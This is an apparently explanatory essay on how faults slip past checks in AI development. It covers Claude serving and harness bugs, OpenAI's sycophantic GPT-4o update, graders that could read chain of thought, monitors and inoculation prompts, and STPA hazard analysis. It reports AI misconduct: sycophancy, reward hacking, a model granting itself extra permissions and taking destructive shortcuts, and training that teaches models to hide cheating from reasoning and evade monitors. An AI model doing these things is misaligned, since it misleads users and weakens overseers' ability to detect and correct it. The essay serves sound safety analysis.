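InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests" (small automatic tests of single pieces of code). Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output, and the promised remedies relied on evaluations of the model. Hearn has a point, since a program can check exactly whether the most likely token is among the candidates, with no model or scoring. A unit test alone might still have passed, because the bug appeared or disappeared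 depending on the surrounding operations. The check would have had to run inside the full serving program, on TPUs, at many batch sizes.

### A default, a cache and a length limit

The 2026 faults were in the harness. They affected Claude Code and the software kit for building agents on the same code. They also affected Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, which, as Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reported, runs on that kit. Programs that called the models directly through the API were not affected.

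The first change was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers, and longer reasoning generally gives better results. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so on 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed what it now called "the wrong tradeoff". The setting had worked as intended and the tests had found the drop in quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

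The cache change was a true integration fault. With each request, Claude Code sends the whole conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The servers cache recent work to avoid processing the same text repeatedly, but they discard the cache after a period of inactivity. If the user then returns, the servers have to process the whole conversation again, which counts against the user's usage limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which someone returns to a 900,000-token session after an hour and uses a significant part of their limit on one message.

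On 26 March, engineers shipped a change to make such returns cheaper and faster. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, but a bug made it remove old reasoning on every later turn as well. Suppose a session contains ten blocks of reasoning when the user leaves for more than an hour. When she returns, Claude Code keeps only the tenth, as intended. The model then adds an eleventh and a twelfth. The next request should contain all three, but it contains only the twelfth. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, Claude Code treated it as a new turn and removed even the reasoning behind the current step.

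The model kept working with less and less record of its own reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also made requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people's usage limits ran out faster than expected. If so, a change meant to save users money cost them more. Some commenters suspected that the company's real aim was to cut its own costs, but the bug would have been the same either way.

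The faulty code passed reviews by several people and by automated tools. It also passed unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program as a user would), automated verification and "dogfooding", where employees use the product in their own work. Most of these checks could have triggered the bug only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to find. One was a server-side trial of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

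Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic located the bug where Claude Code's handling of the conversation met the API and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one repository would have lacked some of the evidence. But this was a single bug, the engineers already knew which changes to examine, and Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug shipped. Nobody can tell how useful the reviewer would have been in March without knowing how many false alarms it raises on sound code.

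The last change added a sentence or two to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the limit shipped with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. The company said that the limit hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt. This is the entanglement described in the previous section, but in instructions rather than weights.

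### How the faults got past the checks

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | Sonnet 4, at very different rates on each platform |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the Claude API |
| Approximate top-k | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
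| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| Reasoning cleared every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |

In both years, several faults overlapped, and each affected a different part of the traffic. No single fault explained all the complaints, and fixing one didn't stop them, so a correct diagnosis could look wrong. In 2025, complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary.

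The evaluations missed most of this. Anthropic's release checks in 2025 included benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, followed by spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. The company found that its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, which is good for users but hides the mistake from a test that scores only the final answer. An average also dilutes a rare fault. If misrouting takes ten points off the score of 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.08 points. (A later section works out how many test items it takes to reveal a small drop.)

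Employees weren't using quite the same product as customers. In 2026, many of them ran builds of Claude Code meant for testing new features, with their own experiments switched on. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made the 2025 faults harder to reproduce. That is a reasonable tradeoff for privacy, but it left engineers dependent on what users chose to send them.

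Users' own records could reveal changes in the model's behaviour. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from reading code before changing it towards changing it straight away. The postmortem does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms she found are consistent with it. Anthropic could have tracked how often the model read a file before editing it without needing a benchmark.

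### Would the first remedies have caught the later faults?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening user privacy. It had already added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

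None of this would have prevented the change of default effort, since the company already knew from its tests that quality was lower and accepted it. Continuous evaluation of the API would have found nothing wrong with the other two changes, because the API was working properly. To catch the cache bug, an evaluation would have had to run through the public version of Claude Code, pause for over an hour and then continue. The length limit is the problem that better evaluation would most likely have caught. A broader evaluation did find it eventually, so a sensitive enough one might have found it before release, but only if it tested the model together with its new instructions.

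The 2025 remedies may still have worked where they applied. Anthropic wrote that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the serving software were unaffected, while in 2025 it took weeks to find the faults there. The company does not credit the new evaluations for this, so it is only a guess that they helped.

The 2026 promises were mostly about the harness:

- More employees will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
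- The automated code reviewer will get access to additional repositories, and customers will get the improved version.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will continue to test the effect of each line. New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.

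These measures are tailored to the faults that prompted them, as the 2025 remedies were, and would have done little about a compiler bug on TPUs. Anthropic also promised to roll out changes to the harness gradually. It was already taking this precaution with its serving software in 2025, when it failed to stop three faults. Using the public build is probably the most general of the new measures, because it does not depend on anyone guessing what the next fault will look like.

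Neither set of promises includes warning users while a fault is still under investigation. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain the problems while users assumed they were doing something wrong. The objection is practical as well as a matter of courtesy, because users who blame themselves don't report problems.

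### Failures of quality

These were failures of quality, and neither postmortem describes an injury, a data leak or a dangerous answer that a safeguard should have stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code. A forgetful model could plausibly write more security holes, but the warning does not establish that this happened. The postmortems also do not show that safety was unaffected. They give no results for how reliably the degraded models refused harmful requests, and evaluations that missed a loss of coding ability could also have missed a decline in safety.

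The same kinds of bugs would affect a safeguard in the same way. Suppose a filter is a language model that answers "block" or "allow" and runs on the same serving software. For a clearly harmful request, it gives "block" a probability of 0.98. If a sampling bug drops the most likely token, the filter answers "allow", and it makes this mistake on exactly the requests where it gave "block" the highest probability. The postmortems record no such failure at Anthropic, but testing the filter's weights, or its code on an ordinary processor, would not rule one out.

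Two incidents at one company, both reported by the company itself, can't show how common such faults are. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a drop in quality is an accident or a policy. In the 2026 postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than two months later, it limited some answers from its new model Fable 5 without telling users. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the limits lasted for the first two days after the June launch and applied to requests about developing advanced language models, about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic dropped the practice on 10 June, and its spokesman Edwin Arbus later called it a mistake. He also distinguished restricting particular capabilities from deliberately spoiling users' work, but a user who gets a worse answer may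 not be able to tell which has happened.

In both episodes, users raised the alarm, and Anthropic credits their detailed reports with helping to isolate the faults. People complain when a programming assistant forgets what it was doing, but when a filter starts letting harmful requests through, the users who benefit have no reason to report it, and everyone else sees a service that works as usual. A fault in a safeguard could therefore last much longer than these did, unless the developer tests the safeguard in the running service.

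## Faults that arise when the training pipeline is assembled

The faults above lay outside the weights, so Anthropic's engineers could end them by correcting or undoing a change. A fault in training, however, alters the weights, so correcting the training code may prevent the fault in the next model but doesn't change what the existing one has learned. The developer can return to an older checkpoint, which also discards everything useful the model has learned since, or train further and hope that this replaces what the model learned from the fault.

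The fault may also outlive the model, because developers use one model's output to train the next. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model was trained early on with transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning.

### One step of training

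Suppose a model is being trained by reinforcement learning to total the invoices in a spreadsheet. Each attempt passes through six steps, and a different team may own the software for each step. The mismatches in the table are invented examples.

| Step | What happens | A possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Software picks a task from a collection | The task names a column that a cleaning script has since renamed |
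| Task environment | A simulated computer gives the model the spreadsheet and some tools | The instructions say to leave out tax, but the stored answer includes it |
| Model output | The model reasons, uses the tools and answers | A length limit cuts off careful attempts, which then count as failures |
| Grader | A program or another model scores the attempt | The grader receives the model's private reasoning along with its answer |
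| Reward | The training code combines the scores into one number | One score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, so the second dominates |
| Weight change | The training code makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely | The attempts came from an older copy of the weights than the code assumes |

In the example of the tax mismatch, the model makes four attempts. Two follow the instructions and get a reward of 0, and two include the tax and get 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the first two less likely and the second two more likely. After enough such tasks, the model learns to ignore instructions about tax. No program crashes, and the average reward rises, as engineers hope it will.

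Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for such contradictions and for reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. It found and fixed many problems this way for Mythos Preview but missed some, and it has not measured how well the process works.

A monitor that reads training attempts provides a second layer of protection. When Anthropic tested a key part of this monitor on realistic reward hacks, it detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. It did not reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also missed a shortcut because of another safeguard, inoculation prompts. Anthropic uses these prompts to tell the model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to break rules in general. Because one of these prompts allowed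 the shortcut, the monitor treated it as permitted and did not flag it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, some of them for deeply personal advice. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

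OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the GPT‑4o update was meant to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, but relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation on 2 May. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, among other things. The feedback change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

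Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. User memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

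An invented example shows how two helpful rewards can do this. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a curt honest answer, a tactful honest answer or a flattering one. The primary reward measures accuracy and usefulness. One new reward predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up, and the other measures how well the answer suits the user's known tastes.

| Answer | Primary | Thumbs | Taste | Primary + thumbs | Primary + taste | All three |
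|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | **10** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tactful | 9 | 2 | 2 | **11** | **11** | 13 |
| Flattering | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | **14** |

With the primary reward alone, the curt answer scores highest. Adding either new reward makes the tactful answer score highest, so both teams can truthfully report an improvement. Adding both new rewards makes the flattering answer score highest. The tactful answer beats the flattering one by 3 points on the primary reward but loses by 2 on each new reward, so the primary reward can outweigh one of them but not both.

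Engineers could look for this by training with all the changes, then retraining with one left out at a time. In the example, removing either new reward brings back the tactful answer. Testing ten changes this way would take 11 training runs, compared with 1,024 for every combination. But the method can miss some faults. If a third new reward also scored flattery 2 points higher, flattery would still win after any one of the three was removed. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports such an experiment, and the company called its explanation an early assessment, so the contribution of each change remains uncertain.

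### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which run on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a sycophancy evaluation. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users.

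The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback that the update had added to the reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, training produces more of it, and the flattery then improves the A/B test results. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. A much larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have revealed the problem.

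The numbers were favourable but the testers were uneasy. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the release process involved hundreds of signals, and noted that odd models are common in AI development and that relying on a qualitative judgment feels risky. The testers were the only check in this case that did not depend on someone having chosen the right thing to measure, though a company that cancelled every release over a tester's hunch would cancel some good ones.

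OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, more weight for hands-on testing, and fuller release notes that include known limitations. Blocking releases on qualitative evidence could stop faults that nobody has thought to measure. None of these measures changes how OpenAI combines separately tested improvements. In its first post, OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback.

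Anthropic took more care to avoid one such combination when training Mythos Preview. During early internal use, the model sometimes gave itself more permissions than it should have or took destructive shortcuts, so the company added training environments that penalised this. These environments did not also reward completing the task. If they had, the model could have scored best by taking the shortcut and hiding it.

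### When the grader can read the reasoning

People and monitoring software can read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs that the model intends to do something it shouldn't. The chain of thought becomes less reliable evidence if training rewards the model for how its reasoning looks.

Suppose a model makes two attempts at a programming task and cheats in both, by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected result. Its reasoning mentions the cheating only in the first attempt. A grader that sees only the code misses the cheating and gives both attempts 0.8, so training favours neither. A grader that also reads the reasoning gives the first 0.3 and the second 0.8. Training then makes the model less likely to mention cheating in its reasoning, but it may go on cheating just as often.

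Anthropic had a policy against training on the chain of thought. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Opus 4.5, its published report on that model's testing, to clarify that it had continued to follow this policy (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error was confined to office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a few science and mathematics environments. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

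Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task without being noticed, its success rate on attempts with long reasoning was about 3.8%, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 had trained with the same error. In a separate experiment, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and it solved the problems just as well. This suggests that the original wording did not contain hidden useful information, but it does not show whether the model now leaves out things it would once have disclosed.

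Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking this property in all of them. It suggests having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of examples contain reasoning, the chance of seeing none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the same inspection has a 1% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 30,000 examples.

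Redwood also proposed an automatic test. Software takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning and grades it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is probably reaching the grader. This tests the assembled pipeline, so nobody has to read every environment's code. Redwood thought a somewhat reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build, though it called its account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also noted that Anthropic's safety argument for the model did not rely much on readable reasoning, so these errors may not reflect the care Anthropic takes elsewhere.

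In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors, scanned its earlier training runs and found some. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI had used an affected grader in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well a monitor can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference on that measure.

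Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence that the exposure did little harm, but showed how a rare effect could go undetected. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. That is 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's own figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic slip.) The averages would barely change, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that training had suppressed something of this kind. It also warned that reasoning can become less informative without any exposure, because rewarding tidy answers can also affect how the model writes its reasoning.

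Anthropic's later models still had the problem. A news summary on the site of the broker Webull reports that the company's August 2026 risk report estimated exposure in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to reduce this to less than 0.1%. The summary also says that a bug in the training data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag, and that Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training. Such a bug could arise if an example contained a bad action followed by a correct report of it, and the training code treated both parts as text to imitate.

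Like the chain of thought, a monitor loses its value if training rewards a model for getting past it. Anthropic therefore does not train directly against its monitors. When a monitor finds a problem, engineers build a separate, simple test that recreates it and use that test to develop a remedy. They then train the remedy with data that is separate from both the monitor and the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for higher-risk training environments. The company modified this classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

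### Chips that stop and chips that miscalculate

Pretraining spreads one calculation over thousands of chips. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average the weight changes they computed and apply the result to every copy, so if one chip stops, the others have to wait.

Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average. In a run with 16,000 chips, one of them will fail about every 2.7 hours. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, and after a failure they replace the faulty machine and continue from the latest one. If saving takes s minutes, the interval between checkpoints is t minutes, and failures occur every m minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly

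s/t + t/(2m).

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work repeated after a failure, which comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is lowest when t = √(2sm). With one minute to save and 164 minutes between failures, the best interval is about 18 minutes, and the run loses 11% of its time. Ten-minute restarts add another 6%. With ten times as many chips, failures would come every 16 minutes, and a ten-minute restart would leave only about six minutes for training. Engineers then need spare machines ready to take over, and much faster ways to save and restart.

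Restarting a training run can introduce an integration fault. The checkpoint must contain both the weights and the run's position in the training data. If the position is missing, the data software returns to the beginning after each failure, so the model trains repeatedly on the early documents and may never reach the last ones. The checkpoint software and the data software can still pass their own tests, and the model's errors may even fall because it has trained on the text before. Engineers can test for this fault by interrupting a short run, resuming it, and checking that it processes the same examples as an uninterrupted run.

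In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error, which makes the fault harder to notice than a chip that stops. If a defect flips the highest exponent bit of the 32-bit floating-point number 0.5, the result is about 1.7 × 10^38, and the run visibly breaks. If it flips the sign bit instead, 0.5 becomes −0.5, and an average over 1,000 copies moves by only 0.001. One such error probably does no harm, but a defective chip might repeat it at every step for weeks.

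If one chip miscalculates, the error enters the average that every copy of the model applies, so comparing the copies' weights afterward doesn't reveal it. Engineers can instead give two chips the same calculation and compare the results before the averaging. For an exact comparison, both chips have to add the numbers in the same order, because rounding depends on the order. If the results differ, engineers still have to find out when the corruption began, since any checkpoint saved after that point contains it.

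## Deciding what the system must do and must never do

A test can only compare a system with some idea of what it should do, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as failure. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and Anthropic's lower effort setting worked as its engineers intended, so neither change failed a check.

Engineers record such decisions as requirements, which are conditions the system must meet, stated precisely enough for someone to check. For example, "The service must answer 99% of requests within two seconds while it receives up to 1,000 requests a second" is a requirement because it gives a behaviour, a limit and the conditions in which the limit applies. "The service should be fast" is too vague to check. Many requirements describe something the system must do, and engineers can demonstrate that it does so by running it. Safety constraints describe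 what the system must never do, such as show one patient's records to another. Engineers cannot prove that a system will always obey a safety constraint just by running it many times without a violation.

Verification means checking the system against its specification. Validation means checking the specification against what people need from the system. A crash at Warsaw in September 1993 shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in flight, so the software of the Airbus A320 had to allow it on the ground and never in the air. According to the safety engineer Thomas (2018), the software checked for a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. Because the aircraft landed one side first in a crosswind and its wheels slid on the wet runway, the software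 kept reverse thrust off for nine seconds. By then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured.

The specification defined a landing incorrectly, and the software ran exactly as designed, so more verification would not have helped. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

### How high-reliability engineers work

Steven Byrnes spent several years as a physicist at an engineering company where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that would fly through the Sun's corona. He now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do what the most capable people do. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes his former colleagues' practice, with the caveat that he was not one of its experts:

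- They know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
- They know the environment in which it must work, including temperatures, vibrations and people trying to break it.
- They have models that start from the properties of the parts and predict how the whole will perform, even when some parts fail.
- They compare these predictions with detailed simulations and laboratory tests, and then with realistic tests at full scale.

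The tests are meant to produce measurements as well as a pass or fail. Suppose engineers calculate that a beam will bend 4 millimetres under a certain load, the limit is 10, and the test shows 6. The beam passes, but the engineers have learned that they don't understand it, and a heavier load might bend it much further than they expect. An AI developer who requires 90% on a benchmark and gets 92% usually had no theory that predicted the score, so the result can't reveal a mistake in their understanding of the system.

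Byrnes adds careful construction, with inspections from the smallest components to the finished product, and organisations that investigate near misses. His colleagues' sensor worked the first time in the sun's corona, although they couldn't test it there beforehand.

### Whether anyone can specify an AI's behaviour

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wanted AI developers to adopt this tradition. In 2021 he wrote that the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough, and that rejecting them wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later he urged researchers to write a proper specification, with "hundreds of pages of documentation" setting out, for each area of application, how the AI should behave and how much error was acceptable.

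Byrnes replies that nobody could write this document for the AI he worries about. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist until Bezos and his employees developed it. An AI that could do the same would be valuable because it would do things its owners couldn't have described in advance. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check.

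He still thinks engineers need the understanding that high-reliability practice demands. The first time such AIs have a chance to seize power irreversibly, they will have to behave acceptably without a rehearsal, just as the sensor had to work on its first flight. He considers the practices on his list the bare minimum for achieving this. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, and he admits he doesn't know how to write such a specification. He also doubts that AI companies have the culture or the time for this work, which a later section discusses.

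Achiam's proposal is therefore strongest for products whose uses a developer can list, and Byrnes's objection is strongest for an AI with an open-ended task. Developers already write long specifications for current models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which are both public. A commenter on Byrnes's post says that writing these specifications is a large part of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT. A specification covers how the model should respond when someone requests a bioweapon or medical advice, or asks whether it is conscious, and it grows as models become more capable. Another commenter thinks such specifications have made current models relatively easy to align.

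A published specification helps with validation because outsiders can argue about whether it requires the right behaviour. It also gives testers something to test against. But even a long specification does not explain why a trained model will follow it in a situation nobody tested. The predictive models on Byrnes's list are meant to explain that. A specification of the model's conduct also covers only one component of the system, so Anthropic's misrouted requests and cache bug would not have violated it.

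### Narrow tasks, spare copies and forbidden outcomes

One commenter thinks Byrnes sets the wrong standard. AI developers could aim for 99.99% success on a narrow task, such as resisting certain attacks in a single call to a model, just as car makers make brakes reliable without being able to predict everything cars will do to society.

Byrnes distinguishes reliability, which is doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, which is continuing to do it when conditions change. He gives the example of a car engineered for a warm, dry indoor track, which could be 99.99% reliable there and almost useless at high speed in cold rain.

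A small experiment illustrates the difference. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest. In calm air, it got past a tree on all 20 test flights. Its success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, among obstacles like those it had trained on.

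Such a limit is a fair answer to Byrnes as long as someone can identify and measure the condition that matters, as an operator can measure wind. But 20 successes in 20 flights within the limit are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Even in calm air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres required by one of the researchers' own safety constraints, yet they scored those flights as successes.

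Nobody has an instrument that shows when an AI meant to invent new kinds of business has left the conditions it was designed for, as a wind gauge can for a system limited by wind speed. Making AI reliable at narrow tasks helps companies that sell narrow products, but Byrnes is worried about an AI whose job is to enter new conditions.

Another reply is that if 99.9% of the copies of an AI behave well, engineers can use some copies to check others, as they build reliable systems from unreliable parts. How well this works depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000, and a second copy reviews each approval. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets through. But the copies have the same weights, so an unfamiliar situation that misleads one may well mislead the other, and then the second review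 adds nothing. Tests in familiar conditions may not reveal these shared mistakes.

Another commenter proposes specifying forbidden outcomes instead of forbidden actions. Engineers would list the losses they want to prevent, then the states in which something outside their control could cause one. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, the device must never be outdoors in a thunderstorm.

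Byrnes anticipates this with the example of an AI that must not break the law. A clever AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If an AI obeys the spirit instead, a single prohibition on doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules. He thinks there is no known way to make an AI reliably obey either the letter or the spirit.

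His argument applies to rules that the AI has to interpret, but it has less force when something outside the AI enforces the constraint. An agent without the password to the backup server can't delete the backups, however it interprets the rule. New conditions can still defeat the constraint, because the agent might find a route that nobody considered, such as persuading an engineer to delete the backups. And no password system can recognise every way of breaking the law. Forbidding outcomes therefore works best for losses that engineers can translate into states a machine or a person can check, and it works only if the engineers have searched carefully for routes to those states. The commenter recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this search.

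### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's work, treats an accident as a failure to control a system, even when every part worked, as in the Mars Polar Lander crash.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) summarises the four steps as identifying the losses to prevent, modelling the system, finding the behaviour to prevent, and asking how that behaviour could occur. Suppose a hospital uses a coding agent to maintain its online booking service. The agent can write a change, deploy it to the live service, and roll it back by restoring the previous version.

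The analysts start with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved cannot accept. Here, a patient might miss treatment (L1), or private medical information might reach the wrong person (L2). They then identify hazards, which must be states of the whole system and not faults in a part:

- H1: The service has lost or altered bookings (L1).
- H2: The service shows one patient's details to another (L2).
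- H3: Patients cannot make or change bookings (L1).

Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "The service must not lose or alter bookings." A second constraint is that, if the service does so anyway, someone must find out and restore the bookings before the appointments are due. Klein (2025) told a conference of reliability engineers that hazard states leave time to act before harm occurs. For example, losing a booking for next month harms nobody today, so someone can still restore it.

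In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. A controller is any person, team, program or model that acts on something else and receives feedback about it. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of what it controls.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Coding agent | Set its permissions, pause it | The agent's reports, alarms |
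| Coding agent | Deployment software | Deploy a change, roll it back | Test results, error rate of the live service |
| Deployment software | Live service | Replace one version with another | Which version each server is running |

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. For each control action, the analysts ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. The table covers two of the agent's actions.

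| | Deploy a change | Roll a change back |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not deploy a security fix while attackers are using the hole (H2) | The agent does not roll back a version that is losing bookings (H1) |
| Given wrongly | The agent deploys a change that swaps days and months in dates (H1) | The agent restores a version that cannot read bookings saved in the new format (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deploys code that uses a new database table before the table exists (H3) | The agent rolls back only after the faulty version has overwritten most bookings (H1) |
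| Wrong duration | The agent stops halfway, so two versions write incompatible records for days (H1) | The agent stops when half the servers have the old version (H1) |

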